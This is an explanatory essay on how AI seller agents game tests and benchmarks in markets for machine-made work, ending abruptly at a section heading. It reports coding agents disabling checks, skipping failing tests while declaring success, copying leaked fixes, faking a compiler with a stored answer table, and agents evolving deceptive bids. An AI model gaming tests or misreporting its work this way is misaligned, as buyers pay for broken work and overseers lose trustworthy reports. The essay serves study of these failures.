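# How AI agents game tests and benchmark scores in markets for machine-made work

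## What is traded, and what stands in for quality?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment account. Agents have begun to trade. A research agent that needs Amazon prices can pay another company's data tool for them, and a firm can let one agent order software from another and pay before any person has read the code. An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it buys or sells for. A *seller agent* produces or offers work for payment, and a *buyer agent* chooses, accepts and pays for the work. Many trades also involve a *platform*, the operator that lists offers, runs tests or keeps records for both sides.

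Buyers in these markets can seldom see directly how good the work is, so they rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for quality, such as the share of tests a program passes or its benchmark score (its result on a standard set of tasks). A seller can raise a proxy by doing better work, but most of the difficulties in these markets arise because sellers can often raise it more cheaply without improving the work.

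### A trade from need to use

Suppose a small firm wants a module that reads its suppliers' invoices and enters them in its accounts. Its buyer agent posts the job with 20 tests, each of which gives the module a sample invoice and compares the result with the correct entry. Seller agents reply with a price and a description of what they would build. The buyer agent picks one seller, runs the 20 tests on the finished module, and accepts and pays for it if all 20 pass. The firm then uses the module for months on invoices that neither agent has seen.

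These are *visible tests*, because the seller can see them while it works. The buyer has no *held-out tests*, which a buyer hides from the seller and runs afterwards. The numbers below are invented and could be in any currency. Later calculations use them.

| What the seller delivers | Cost to the seller | Price if all 20 tests pass | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound module | 10 | 15 | 20 |
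| Module that only passes the tests | 2 | 15 | 4 |

The second module has some value because it handles the sample layouts and perhaps a few similar ones. When the buyer agent pays, it sees the same 20 passes for either module.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agent trade on the Ethereum blockchain, sets out one way to handle the acceptance of work. The client locks its budget in escrow. Once the provider submits a reference to the finished work, only a third role, the evaluator, can mark the job complete or reject it. Completion releases the money to the provider, while rejection or a missed deadline returns it to the client. The evaluator may be the client itself or a program that runs automatic checks. The draft does not specify how the evaluator should judge the work, and it makes giving a reason optional. It recommends that each completed job count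 towards the provider's reputation, so one wrong acceptance can mislead later buyers.

Other payments have no acceptance step. Under x402, a protocol for paying over the web, an agent requests a resource, receives the payment terms and signs a transfer in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the dollar). An intermediary, called a facilitator, then submits the transfer to the blockchain. *A402* (2026), a proposal for tying payment to delivery, objects that facilitators do this without verifying that anyone has performed the service. This order also limits what a buyer can check before paying. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents 80 purchasing tasks with real stablecoin payments over x402 but simulated sellers. Before paying, an agent could compare the quote with the listed price, check whether the quote had expired and look up its own past purchases, but it could compare the item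 with the request only after paying.

### Goods that are hard to judge after delivery

Economists use the term credence goods, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) credit to Darby and Karni, for goods whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even after consuming them. Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that the literature uses the term in two senses. In the first, customers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards whether they are better off, as with a car repair. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. Machine-made work mostly fits the second sense. The firm knows that it wants correct entries in its accounts but may not be able to tell whether it got them. Software is a somewhat milder case because a faulty import may show up at the end of the year, though only after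 the seller has been paid.

Code patches, or proposed changes to an existing program, have the best checks of any of these goods, but those checks still miss many problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers patches that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. The maintainers who decide what goes into those projects would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after comments as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on ability. But a buyer agent that pays as soon as the tests pass also gets an unrevised first version.

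Data returned by a tool is harder to check, because a wrong price looks like any other price and the buyer would need a second source to notice the error. The tool's listing may not help either. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten tools advertised as Amazon data tools on Apify, an online store for data tools, and four of them answered none of the test questions.

Even specialists struggle to check research reports. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers, let them propose questions from their own fields, and asked them to check claims in the reports that AI systems wrote in answer. Among these the team hid some claims whose truth it already knew, and it warned the researchers that full pay depended on hidden checks. The researchers judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Most of the hidden claims contained a planted error,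 so the figure doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary reading. Checking a single claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, reports that 10 to 20% of claims could not be verified from their own citations. One report said a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives 3 November. A reader needs no expertise to catch that error, but does have to open the page.

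Access to whole models is also for sale, usually by the request, and the buyer cannot see which model is answering. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers' programs send requests) at three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model by the characteristics of its answers. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A reseller can change the model behind an endpoint at any time, so a good result can become outdated.

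A buyer may also hire or buy an entire agent, and then quality means performance on tasks that nobody has set yet. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar describe a client who sees neither the agent's ability nor its effort. Hidden effort creates *moral hazard*, in which a seller can cut effort or cost where the buyer cannot observe it. Hidden ability can create a *lemons market*, in which buyers cannot tell good from bad, so they pay for the average and good sellers leave. The client in their model can at least make payment depend on the value of the output. The firm with the invoices does not know that value when it pays, so it can only make payment depend on the tests.

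### Proxies before, during and after the sale

Before the purchase, a buyer agent has benchmark scores, the seller's own description and often a score from the platform. Apify's *Actor Quality is here* (2025) announced an automated score for every public tool, or "Actor", in its store. According to Apify's guide for sellers, *Actor quality score*, the score runs from 0 to 100 and draws on reliability, popularity, user feedback, ease of use, clear pricing, limited permissions, the developer's past success and the consistency of the tool's texts. The score correlates strongly with a tool's place in search results, including those from the search function that outside AI agents use. Reliability covers the share of runs that succeed and the results of automated tests. The guide does not mention checking whether the returned data is accurate, and a seller can improve some parts of the score by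 editing text.

The usual proxy for code quality at acceptance is a test suite, a collection of automatic checks like the firm's 20. Bad work that a check accepts is a *false pass*, and good work that it rejects is a *false fail*. Many of the patches in METR's study are close to false passes, though maintainers sometimes refuse code that works. OpenAI observes that tests from open-source projects can produce false fails, because they were written to confirm one particular change and may reject a different correct solution.

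No test suite can run on a market report or a legal summary, so buyers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades an output or chooses between outputs. It costs little and can assess almost anything, but its answers may be wrong. An *audit* is a more accurate but more expensive inspection of some or all of the delivered work. For the firm, this could mean a bookkeeper checking a month of imported invoices by hand.

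After a sale, ratings and payment records help the next buyer choose, though reviewers can report only the faults they noticed. Apify's *Monitor your Actor's rating* describes a weighted average that gives more weight to recent reviews and those from trusted users. This average affects the quality score and the search ranking.

A record of payments is weaker evidence of real sales than it looks, because a seller can build a long sales history by paying itself at almost no cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined x402 payments on two blockchains. On one of them, Base, it counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. In 21.2% of these payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 63.8% moved within clusters of linked wallets, which may be deliberate padding or a payment company's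 internal bookkeeping; the researchers do not claim to know which. Only 15% reached anyone outside the payer's known cluster. The network fees for all these payments came to about $355,583, and the facilitators paid them.

### Gaming, honest error and fraud

*Proxy gaming* means raising the proxy without raising quality to match, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In machine learning, *reward hacking* means that a system scores well on its measure without doing what the designers wanted the measure to capture.

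The invoice module can produce the same test results whether the seller has made an honest error, gamed the test or committed fraud. Say the seller agent writes a general invoice reader but does not know that Swiss invoices may separate thousands with an apostrophe. None of the 20 samples is Swiss, so the module passes, and the seller has made an honest error. If the agent instead writes code that recognises the 20 samples and returns the expected entries, it has gamed the proxy. If it also tells the buyer that it tried the module on a thousand real invoices, knowing that it did not, the sale becomes fraud, because the seller has lied to get paid. Staying silent about gaming can also amount to fraud, though people will disagree about some cases.

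It makes sense for a buyer to define cheating by its effect, as Hamin and Edelman do in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between a test's purpose and its implementation in a way that ruins the measurement. They separate cases in which the model finds the answers, for example in a newer version of the code online, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. One agent in their records passed its tests by disabling the lines that did the checking. Their definition does not depend on what the model intended, which outsiders can rarely establish. In the audit of model resellers, Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence does not prove that the operator meant to deceive. Tang and colleagues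 get a little closer to establishing a seller's intent by checking each seller's claims against the evidence the seller had in hand as well as what the tool returned.

### Which of these markets exist

Several of these markets were operating in 2026. Apify charges for its tools by use and lets outside agents search for them. Resellers of model access have paying customers, including researchers. Zhang and colleagues found the resellers' endpoints in 187 academic papers. Competitions such as Ridges and ORO pay developers whose agents score highest on a benchmark. The x402 economy also has real trade, but less than its catalogue suggests. Ling and colleagues traced 25,163 listings on Base to 811 payment recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned at least $10.

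Markets in which agents handle the whole trade on both sides exist mainly as experiments. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market in which agents for customers and for invented restaurants and building contractors search, negotiate and pay. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), agents hire one another for benchmark tasks and decide how much to pay without seeing the true score. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) puts copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides of a market for expert services. A seller there can supply a cheap treatment that leaves the problem unsolved, like the module that only passes the tests, or supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

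Researchers who run such simulations know how good each delivery was because they set up the goods themselves. That knowledge is scarce in live markets. The reseller audit measured real products on sale but did not follow individual purchases. Tang and colleagues ran real tools, but the buying took place in a laboratory.

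## Why would a seller work for the test instead of the buyer?

In the invoice example, a seller earns 15 − 10 = 5 by writing a sound module and 15 − 2 = 13 by writing one that only passes the 20 tests. The price is 15 either way, so the extra 8 comes from lower costs. A higher price doesn't help. At 30, the profits are 20 and 28, and the gap is still 8. The buyer gains 20 − 15 = 5 from the sound module but loses 15 − 4 = 11 on the other, so gaming costs the buyer 16 and gains the seller 8.

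This is moral hazard, because the firm pays the same for either module. If the firm could instead pay three quarters of what the module turned out to be worth, the seller would earn 15 − 10 = 5 from sound work and 3 − 2 = 1 from gamed work, and would do better by serving the buyer. The firm learns the module's worth too late to pay this way, but it could also make sound work more profitable than gamed work by inspecting enough deliveries and refusing to pay for gamed ones.

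AI sellers can also hide which model they run and how many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) they use on a job. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a seller that hides both choices from the buyer and changes models once its share of the reward crosses a threshold. They set the costs and abilities from pairs of real models on two benchmarks, then let buyer and seller learn with bandit algorithms, which try options and favor those that have earned more. Both learned strategies close to those the theory predicts, so a seller can find the profitable choice by trial and error.

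### Paying for one part of the work

Sellers can usually divide their effort between what the buyer tests and what the buyer doesn't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of this problem, and one of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and written expression to drill whatever the exam covered. Some teachers went further. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

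In a small version of their model, the seller puts effort *t* into behaviour that the buyer tests and *u* into behaviour that the buyer doesn't test. The buyer pays *w* for each unit of *t*, and the seller's cost of effort is (*t* + *u* − 4)²/2. The 4 means that the seller will do four units of work without any reward for performance, as someone who likes the job up to a point might. Each unit beyond four costs the seller more than the last.

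If *w* is 0, the seller does four units and doesn't care how it divides them, so the buyer can ask for two of each. If *w* is 1, moving a unit of effort from *u* to *t* earns the seller 1 more and leaves its cost unchanged, because the cost depends only on the total. The seller moves everything into *t*, then adds effort until another unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at *t* = 5.

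Raising *w* cannot fix this, since it only makes each unit moved out of *u* more profitable. The seller chooses *t* = 4 + *w* and *u* = 0 for any positive *w*. Whether that hurts depends on how much the buyer needs the untested part. The last two columns below show the joint gain, the buyer's value minus the seller's effort cost. Pay cancels out because it only moves money between them.

| Pay per tested unit, *w* | Tested effort, *t* | Untested effort, *u* | Joint gain if value is *t* × *u* | Joint gain if value is *t* + *u* |
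|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

When the work is worthless without its untested part, as in the fourth column, flat pay is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any such job, even if the seller doesn't mind risk. When more tested work can make up for missing untested work, a moderate reward works better. They use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. The bonus would draw the builder's attention away from care and good advice, which nobody can measure. Commercial clients can specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed more safely.

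A flat fee makes sense for the firm only if its software seller does careful work by default, because the result depends on the four units that the seller supplies anyway. Whether a seller agent does so depends on the agent and can't be determined from the model. In the invoice example, sound work costs the seller 8 more than gamed work, so under a flat fee the seller would still save 8 by gaming the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks that make each other easier. If writing a general invoice reader were the easiest way to pass the tests, paying for passes would also get the untested work done.

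### Can any finite test avoid this?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the argument to AI agents in general. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort. They conclude that the agent will put less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the buyer would choose, however the developer trained it.

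Besides these five assumptions, their proof needs the agent to divide its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum. For a dimension with importance *v* to the buyer and weight *r* in the evaluation, the agent's weight is λ*r* + (1 − λ)*v* when the evaluation covers it and only (1 − λ)*v* when it doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the buyer's interest, drives the agent's behaviour.

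Suppose the firm cares equally about invoices that resemble the samples and invoices that don't, so *v* is 1 for both, while the tests cover only the first kind, with *r* = 1. Suppose also that the quality of the work on each kind rises with the square root of the effort put into it. If the agent has ten units of effort, the firm wants five spent on each kind. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends eight on the tested kind and two on the other, and the firm loses about 5% of the value it could have had. At λ = 0.9, the agent spends roughly 9.9 and 0.1, and the loss is about 23%. The result therefore guarantees some distortion whenever every dimension is worth some effort, but the distortion may be small.

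Wang and Huang acknowledge that this first result is a special case of the 1991 model. They mainly add a way to predict the distortion. For each dimension, they divide the weight the agent gives it by the weight the buyer gives it, which yields 1 and 0.5 in the example at λ = 0.5. An employer can rarely work out such figures for a human worker, but a developer can examine the reward model, the program that scores outputs during training, and calculate how it weights each dimension.

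With a fixed budget, a covered dimension with an index above 1 does not always get too much effort, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, if three equally important dimensions have evaluation weights of 1.2, 5 and 0, and λ is one half, the first has an index of 1.1. Under square-root returns, it gets about 12% of the effort instead of a third, because the second gets most of the effort.

Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create at least 55 things to check and twenty create at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of these things that it covers shrinks towards zero. This follows from counting, so it holds however the agent behaves. Wang and Huang also claim that gaming gets worse without limit, but the count alone can't establish that, since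 many of the added things to check may hardly matter to the buyer.

One overall score could solve the problem if it were the right number, although they reject this idea because the agent would learn about only one dimension from it. A payment of three quarters of the module's worth, for example, would make sound work the better choice if anyone knew the amount in time.

A buyer can end up better off than before even when the seller puts too little effort into untested work. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example where the sum of two features matters but the proxy counts only the first. Pushing the proxy as far as resources allow gives a total of about 4.25, which is slightly better for someone who started with two units of each feature and clearly worse for someone who started with three of each. Neth's condition for harm is that some ignored feature is in reasonable shape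 today and losing it would leave things worse than they are now. A firm whose bookkeeper already enters every invoice correctly therefore has more to lose from a module built for the test than a firm whose accounts are a mess.

### Training, tuning and survival

A gamed module can reach the buyer without any seller comparing 5 with 13, for example because of how the model was trained. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model on many tasks and adjusts it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. If code that recognises the sample cases scores as well as general code and is easier to find, training will strengthen the habit of writing such code, possibly long before anyone offers the model's work for sale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a related case, in which models compete for an audience's approval, and found that training for approval also increased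 harmful behaviour. They expect sales agents in markets between machines to train against simulated customer agents.

A developer can also tune a product without changing the model, by trying different instructions and keeping the ones that score best. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows how this can remove the step the score was meant to encourage. In the paper's game, two agents each pick from a list of options with visible values. One option in each list is secretly unsafe, and each agent can pay to learn the other's unsafe option and post a warning. When an automatic prompt optimiser tuned the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to the game's score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

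In the cases used for tuning, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success dropped to 12.5% and then to zero. A buyer who looked only at the original score would have thought the product was perfect. Malenfant also tried a tuning method that gave credit for information that changed the outcome. Muse, tuned this way, kept buying the information under every pattern.

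Even if no seller tunes its agent to the tests, competition can favour sellers whose agents happen to game them. A seller whose agent writes narrow code at a cost of 2 can undercut one whose agent writes sound code at 10, and if both pass the tests, the cheaper seller may be the one that stays in business. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a 1950 passage in which the economist Armen Alchian makes the general point that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning or luck produced them.

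*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions. The copies differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Whenever a copy went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of a profitable survivor's instructions. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so their behavior could shift only through these replacements.

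In one version, each token cost one unit and mistakes cost nothing. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Over 25 rounds, average use fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions included phrases like "You are a silent calculator". In the other version, tokens were free and each wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so rewording alone does not explain the fall to 10%.

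Nobody in this market planned to sell bad answers. Short answers were cheaper to produce, and this model's were usually wrong. However, the researchers arranged for successful instructions to spread, and they tested one model on one kind of task, with no buyers choosing between sellers. In a real market, selection is weaker where buyers seldom switch or sellers can't copy a rival's methods, though a firm can copy its own best-selling agent at almost no cost.

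In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the sellers adapt on purpose. Two agents bid for a contract, review how the session went and rewrite their own instructions. When deception was allowed, one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, went from winning 12% of its bids to winning 56%, and it made false claims more often. The client was another language model that saw only the bids. Instructing agents to be honest might restrain sellers like these, but it offers less protection where competition keeps replacing the instructions.

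### The objection that language models do not maximise profit

A calculation such as 13 against 5 predicts a seller's behaviour only if the seller responds to it, and there is reason to doubt that language models do. Neth notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Promising the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect on their performance. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market. When only reputation restrained sellers, the dishonest share of profit stayed between about 3% and 4% whether they faced higher fees, a price war or debts.

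These results are weaker evidence against gaming than they seem. Belotti and colleagues offered the models money for doing better but no easier way to get the same reward, and the models already solved several of the tasks almost perfectly. Malenfant's experiment is closer to the seller's problem. In a version of the game with a scripted partner, the agent knew its payoffs, and Malenfant varied how much of the team's reward it would receive for buying the information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always bought the information when doing so left it slightly better off and never when it left it slightly worse off. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point.

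When paired with a scripted partner, Anthropic's Fable 5 bought the information in 97.9% of the decisions where this reduced its own payoff, although it correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But in the full game, without the scripted partner, the share of cases in which Fable bought the information fell from 55.6% to zero as the price rose. The same model can therefore look indifferent to cost in one setting and sensitive to it in another, which makes it hard to say whether models in general maximise profit.

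The objection gives some reason to doubt that every seller agent will work out the most profitable choice and take it. It is much weaker against the claim that training, tuning and market survival can favor agents that work for the test, because none of these requires the agent to care about money. The firm behind the agent usually does care, and it decides which model and instructions to keep. A careful model resembles the seller that supplies four units of effort without being asked, but the firm may replace it with a less careful one that passes the same tests at lower cost.

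An experiment could separate these explanations by raising the amount a seller saves through gaming, keeping the task, visible tests and instructions the same, and measuring true quality with held-out tests. If quality fell as soon as the agents learned of the larger saving, they would be responding to profit. If it fell only after developers had tuned their products or weaker sellers had gone out of business, the cause would be selection. If it stayed the same through many rounds of competition, even though gamed work passed and cost less to make, the objection would be much stronger.

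## How often do coding agents pass the tests without doing the work?

Software offers the best evidence on this question because researchers can rerun a finished program on tests the agent never saw. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents exploited the test on 0% to 73% of the tasks they passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Rates also differ between studies because some researchers count every fault that the visible tests missed, while others count only cases in which they can show that the agent knowingly took a shortcut.

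### Ways to pass a test suite

The crudest way to pass the tests without doing the work is to store the answers. For example, an invoice module can recognise the 20 samples and return the expected entries. An agent can also do some real work but fit it to the test cases. Luo and colleagues describe a task that revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a constant that happened to produce a result starting with those characters, and submitted that result.

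An agent with access to the tests can weaken them or run only those it expects to pass. One agent saw that its change had broken a test, reran the suite in a mode that skipped that test, and declared success. Copying a leaked solution may be even easier, since many benchmark tasks come from open-source projects whose developers have already published the fix.

An agent can also build features that work alone but not together. Suppose the invoice module handles foreign currencies and credit notes correctly on their own, but enters a credit note in a foreign currency with the wrong sign. If each of the 20 tests covers one feature, the module passes them all. This can happen without any attempt to cheat if the agent works through the tests one at a time.

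A copied fix usually works, so a firm that wanted only that repair loses little. But a firm that hires the agent because of its benchmark score may lose much more, because the firm's next problem has no published fix for the agent to copy.

### Features that work only alone

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to catch programs whose features don't work together. Its 30 programming tasks range in size from a parser for JSON, a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, a skeleton of the code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The researchers hold back an average of 93 more tests, which combine the same features.

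One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in a single query. According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification. For each task, they also supply a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so the tasks are possible.

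Their measure is a simple subtraction:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A database program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests has a Δ of 65 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which they paired with several other models. In roughly 2,000 runs, the agents' visible scores were mostly close to perfect, but their held-out scores were often far lower. For Claude Code, the gap between the two averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its successive attempts.

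Larger programs had larger gaps. The paper's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but doesn't specify which measure of the gap it means. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. The figure therefore describes how fast the bad cases get worse, although the average gap grew too. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Size is still a poor predictor for any one program, because the fitted trend explains only about a fifth of the variation.

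Size may not be the whole cause of the increase either, because the larger programs are also tested more thinly. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, though the long programs have about nine times as much code. That is about ten visible tests per thousand lines for short programs and about one for long programs. A buyer who ordered a larger program and wrote more tests to match might see a smaller increase, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of thinner testing.

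The gap between visible and held-out scores was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and found that held-out scores rose with ability while visible scores stayed nearly the same. A seller could therefore switch to a cheaper model and deliver a worse program with the same clean test report.

The agents revised their programs repeatedly, and the researchers measured the gap, Δ, after each round. The typical gap never disappeared, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in later rounds. In the worst tenth of cases, the gap stayed large throughout and often grew.

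An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up small routines that run on graphics chips. After 10 rounds, 26.4% of tasks showed a better public score without any real improvement, and after 100 rounds 57.8% did. Some of these cases may not be gaming, however, because the study counted an improvement as real only if a whole model trained faster. A routine can become much faster without noticeably shortening training if it takes up little of the total time.

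In the most striking case in *SpecBench*, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each test and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

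An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search program managing the run selected attempts by their visible scores, so it kept the table.

### What the gap can and cannot show

Δ can be sizeable even when an agent hasn't gamed the tests, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of its uses, independently of the others. Tests of single features will then pass 95% of the time, but tests that need four features at once will pass only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. This gives a Δ of about 14 points without any gaming. Zhao and colleagues therefore read too much into Δ when they call it the "reward hacking gap" and treat a value of zero as a sign that no hacking happened.

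A program that doesn't work can also have no gap. Some of the compilers in the study scored a Δ of zero because they failed both sets of tests. A buyer needs to know the held-out pass rate as well as the gap.

The researchers also inspected programs by hand to find out why they failed. They found far more disconnected features and neglected edge cases than deliberate exploits like the stored table, which were rare. The database program with the 65-point gap failed because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that its code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to working towards separate checks without building the shared structure underneath, not to deliberate hacking.

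One of their experiments helps separate neglect from inability. They added visible tests that combined features, so the agents could see what the held-out tests would require. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests the agent could do the work but had no reason to. On the compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. In those cases, the agents probably couldn't combine the features properly even when they tried.

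Sometimes the tests are at fault. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision for a separate project. The developers had checked it against a well-known suite of more than 900 programs, and it handled all of them. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests. It did well on valid programs that combined features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the suite that guided its development contained only valid ones.

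If the invoice module enters the wrong amounts, the firm loses the same money whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause. If the seller agent stored the answers, hidden tests may catch it next time. If the agent could not make the features work together, the firm needs a better agent or a smaller job. If nobody wrote a test for credit notes, the firm should write one.

### Reading the records of passing runs

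Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for causes by examining how agents passed. They collected 3,810 passing attempts from 29 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A simple program first scanned the record of each attempt for warning signs, such as a command that opened the project's history or a file used in grading. A language model then read the record and judged whether the agent had earned the pass. A second judge, told to challenge the verdict, reviewed the same record, and another model settled disagreements.

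The judges treated every pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it. They called a pass unearned if the agent had not done the intended work. They called it a violation only if the record also showed how the agent had cheated, that it knew what it was doing, and that the shortcut was relevant to the grade. A violation is a narrower category than proxy gaming, which doesn't require intent.

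Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand to check the automatic judges. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31. The check is small and leaves out the eight attempts the researchers disagreed on, which were presumably the hardest to judge.

The table covers the four models with the clearest change. Each entry is the percentage of passed tasks with a violation, followed in brackets by the percentage with any unearned pass.

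| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 73 (73) | 11 (11) | 68 (70) | 0 (4) |
| SWE Atlas TW (writing tests) | 10 (14) | 2 (2) | 4 (13) | 0 (0) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 1 (3) | 3 (6) | 13 (13) | 0 (0) |
| Agents' Last Exam (specialist computer tasks) | 10 (48) | 10 (19) | 13 (13) | 4 (4) |
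| MCP Atlas (using online tools) | 0 (4) | 0 (2) | – | 0 (1) |

The very high rates on SWE-Bench Pro come mostly from copying. In many of the violations, the agent's copy of the project still had the official fix in its version history. In one case, GPT-5.6 found the fix there and submitted code that matched it almost line for line. The same models seldom committed violations on MCP Atlas. A figure like 73% therefore depends as much on how easily an agent could reach the answer as on the model.

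Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the study, had much lower violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better behaviour, because they didn't give every run the same access to the internet or project histories, and some of the newer models may have had fewer chances to copy. They also checked whether the rates fell because failed tasks are left out of the calculation, since a model that stops copying may fail tasks it used to pass. This explains little of the fall, because on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%.

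Fable 5 had the higher raw score, passing 52 of 70 tasks to Fable 5.1's 36. Excluding passes that involved violations leaves Fable 5 with 13 and Fable 5.1 with 32. A buyer who went by the raw score would have preferred the model with fewer honest passes, though Fable 5 might have solved some of the tasks it copied if it hadn't had access to the answers.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for a small coding model that Microsoft researchers trained with hidden tests. An automatic scan flagged 21.3% of the model's attempts as suspicious, but a panel of language models confirmed only about 2.5% as attempted hacks. Most of these tried to weaken the grading tests, and all of them failed because the system restored the original tests before grading. The 2.5% is a share of all attempts, so it is not directly comparable with the 73%, which is a share of passed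 tasks. But the drop from 21.3% to 2.5% suggests that not every look at a project's history should be counted as cheating.

### When the checker is to blame

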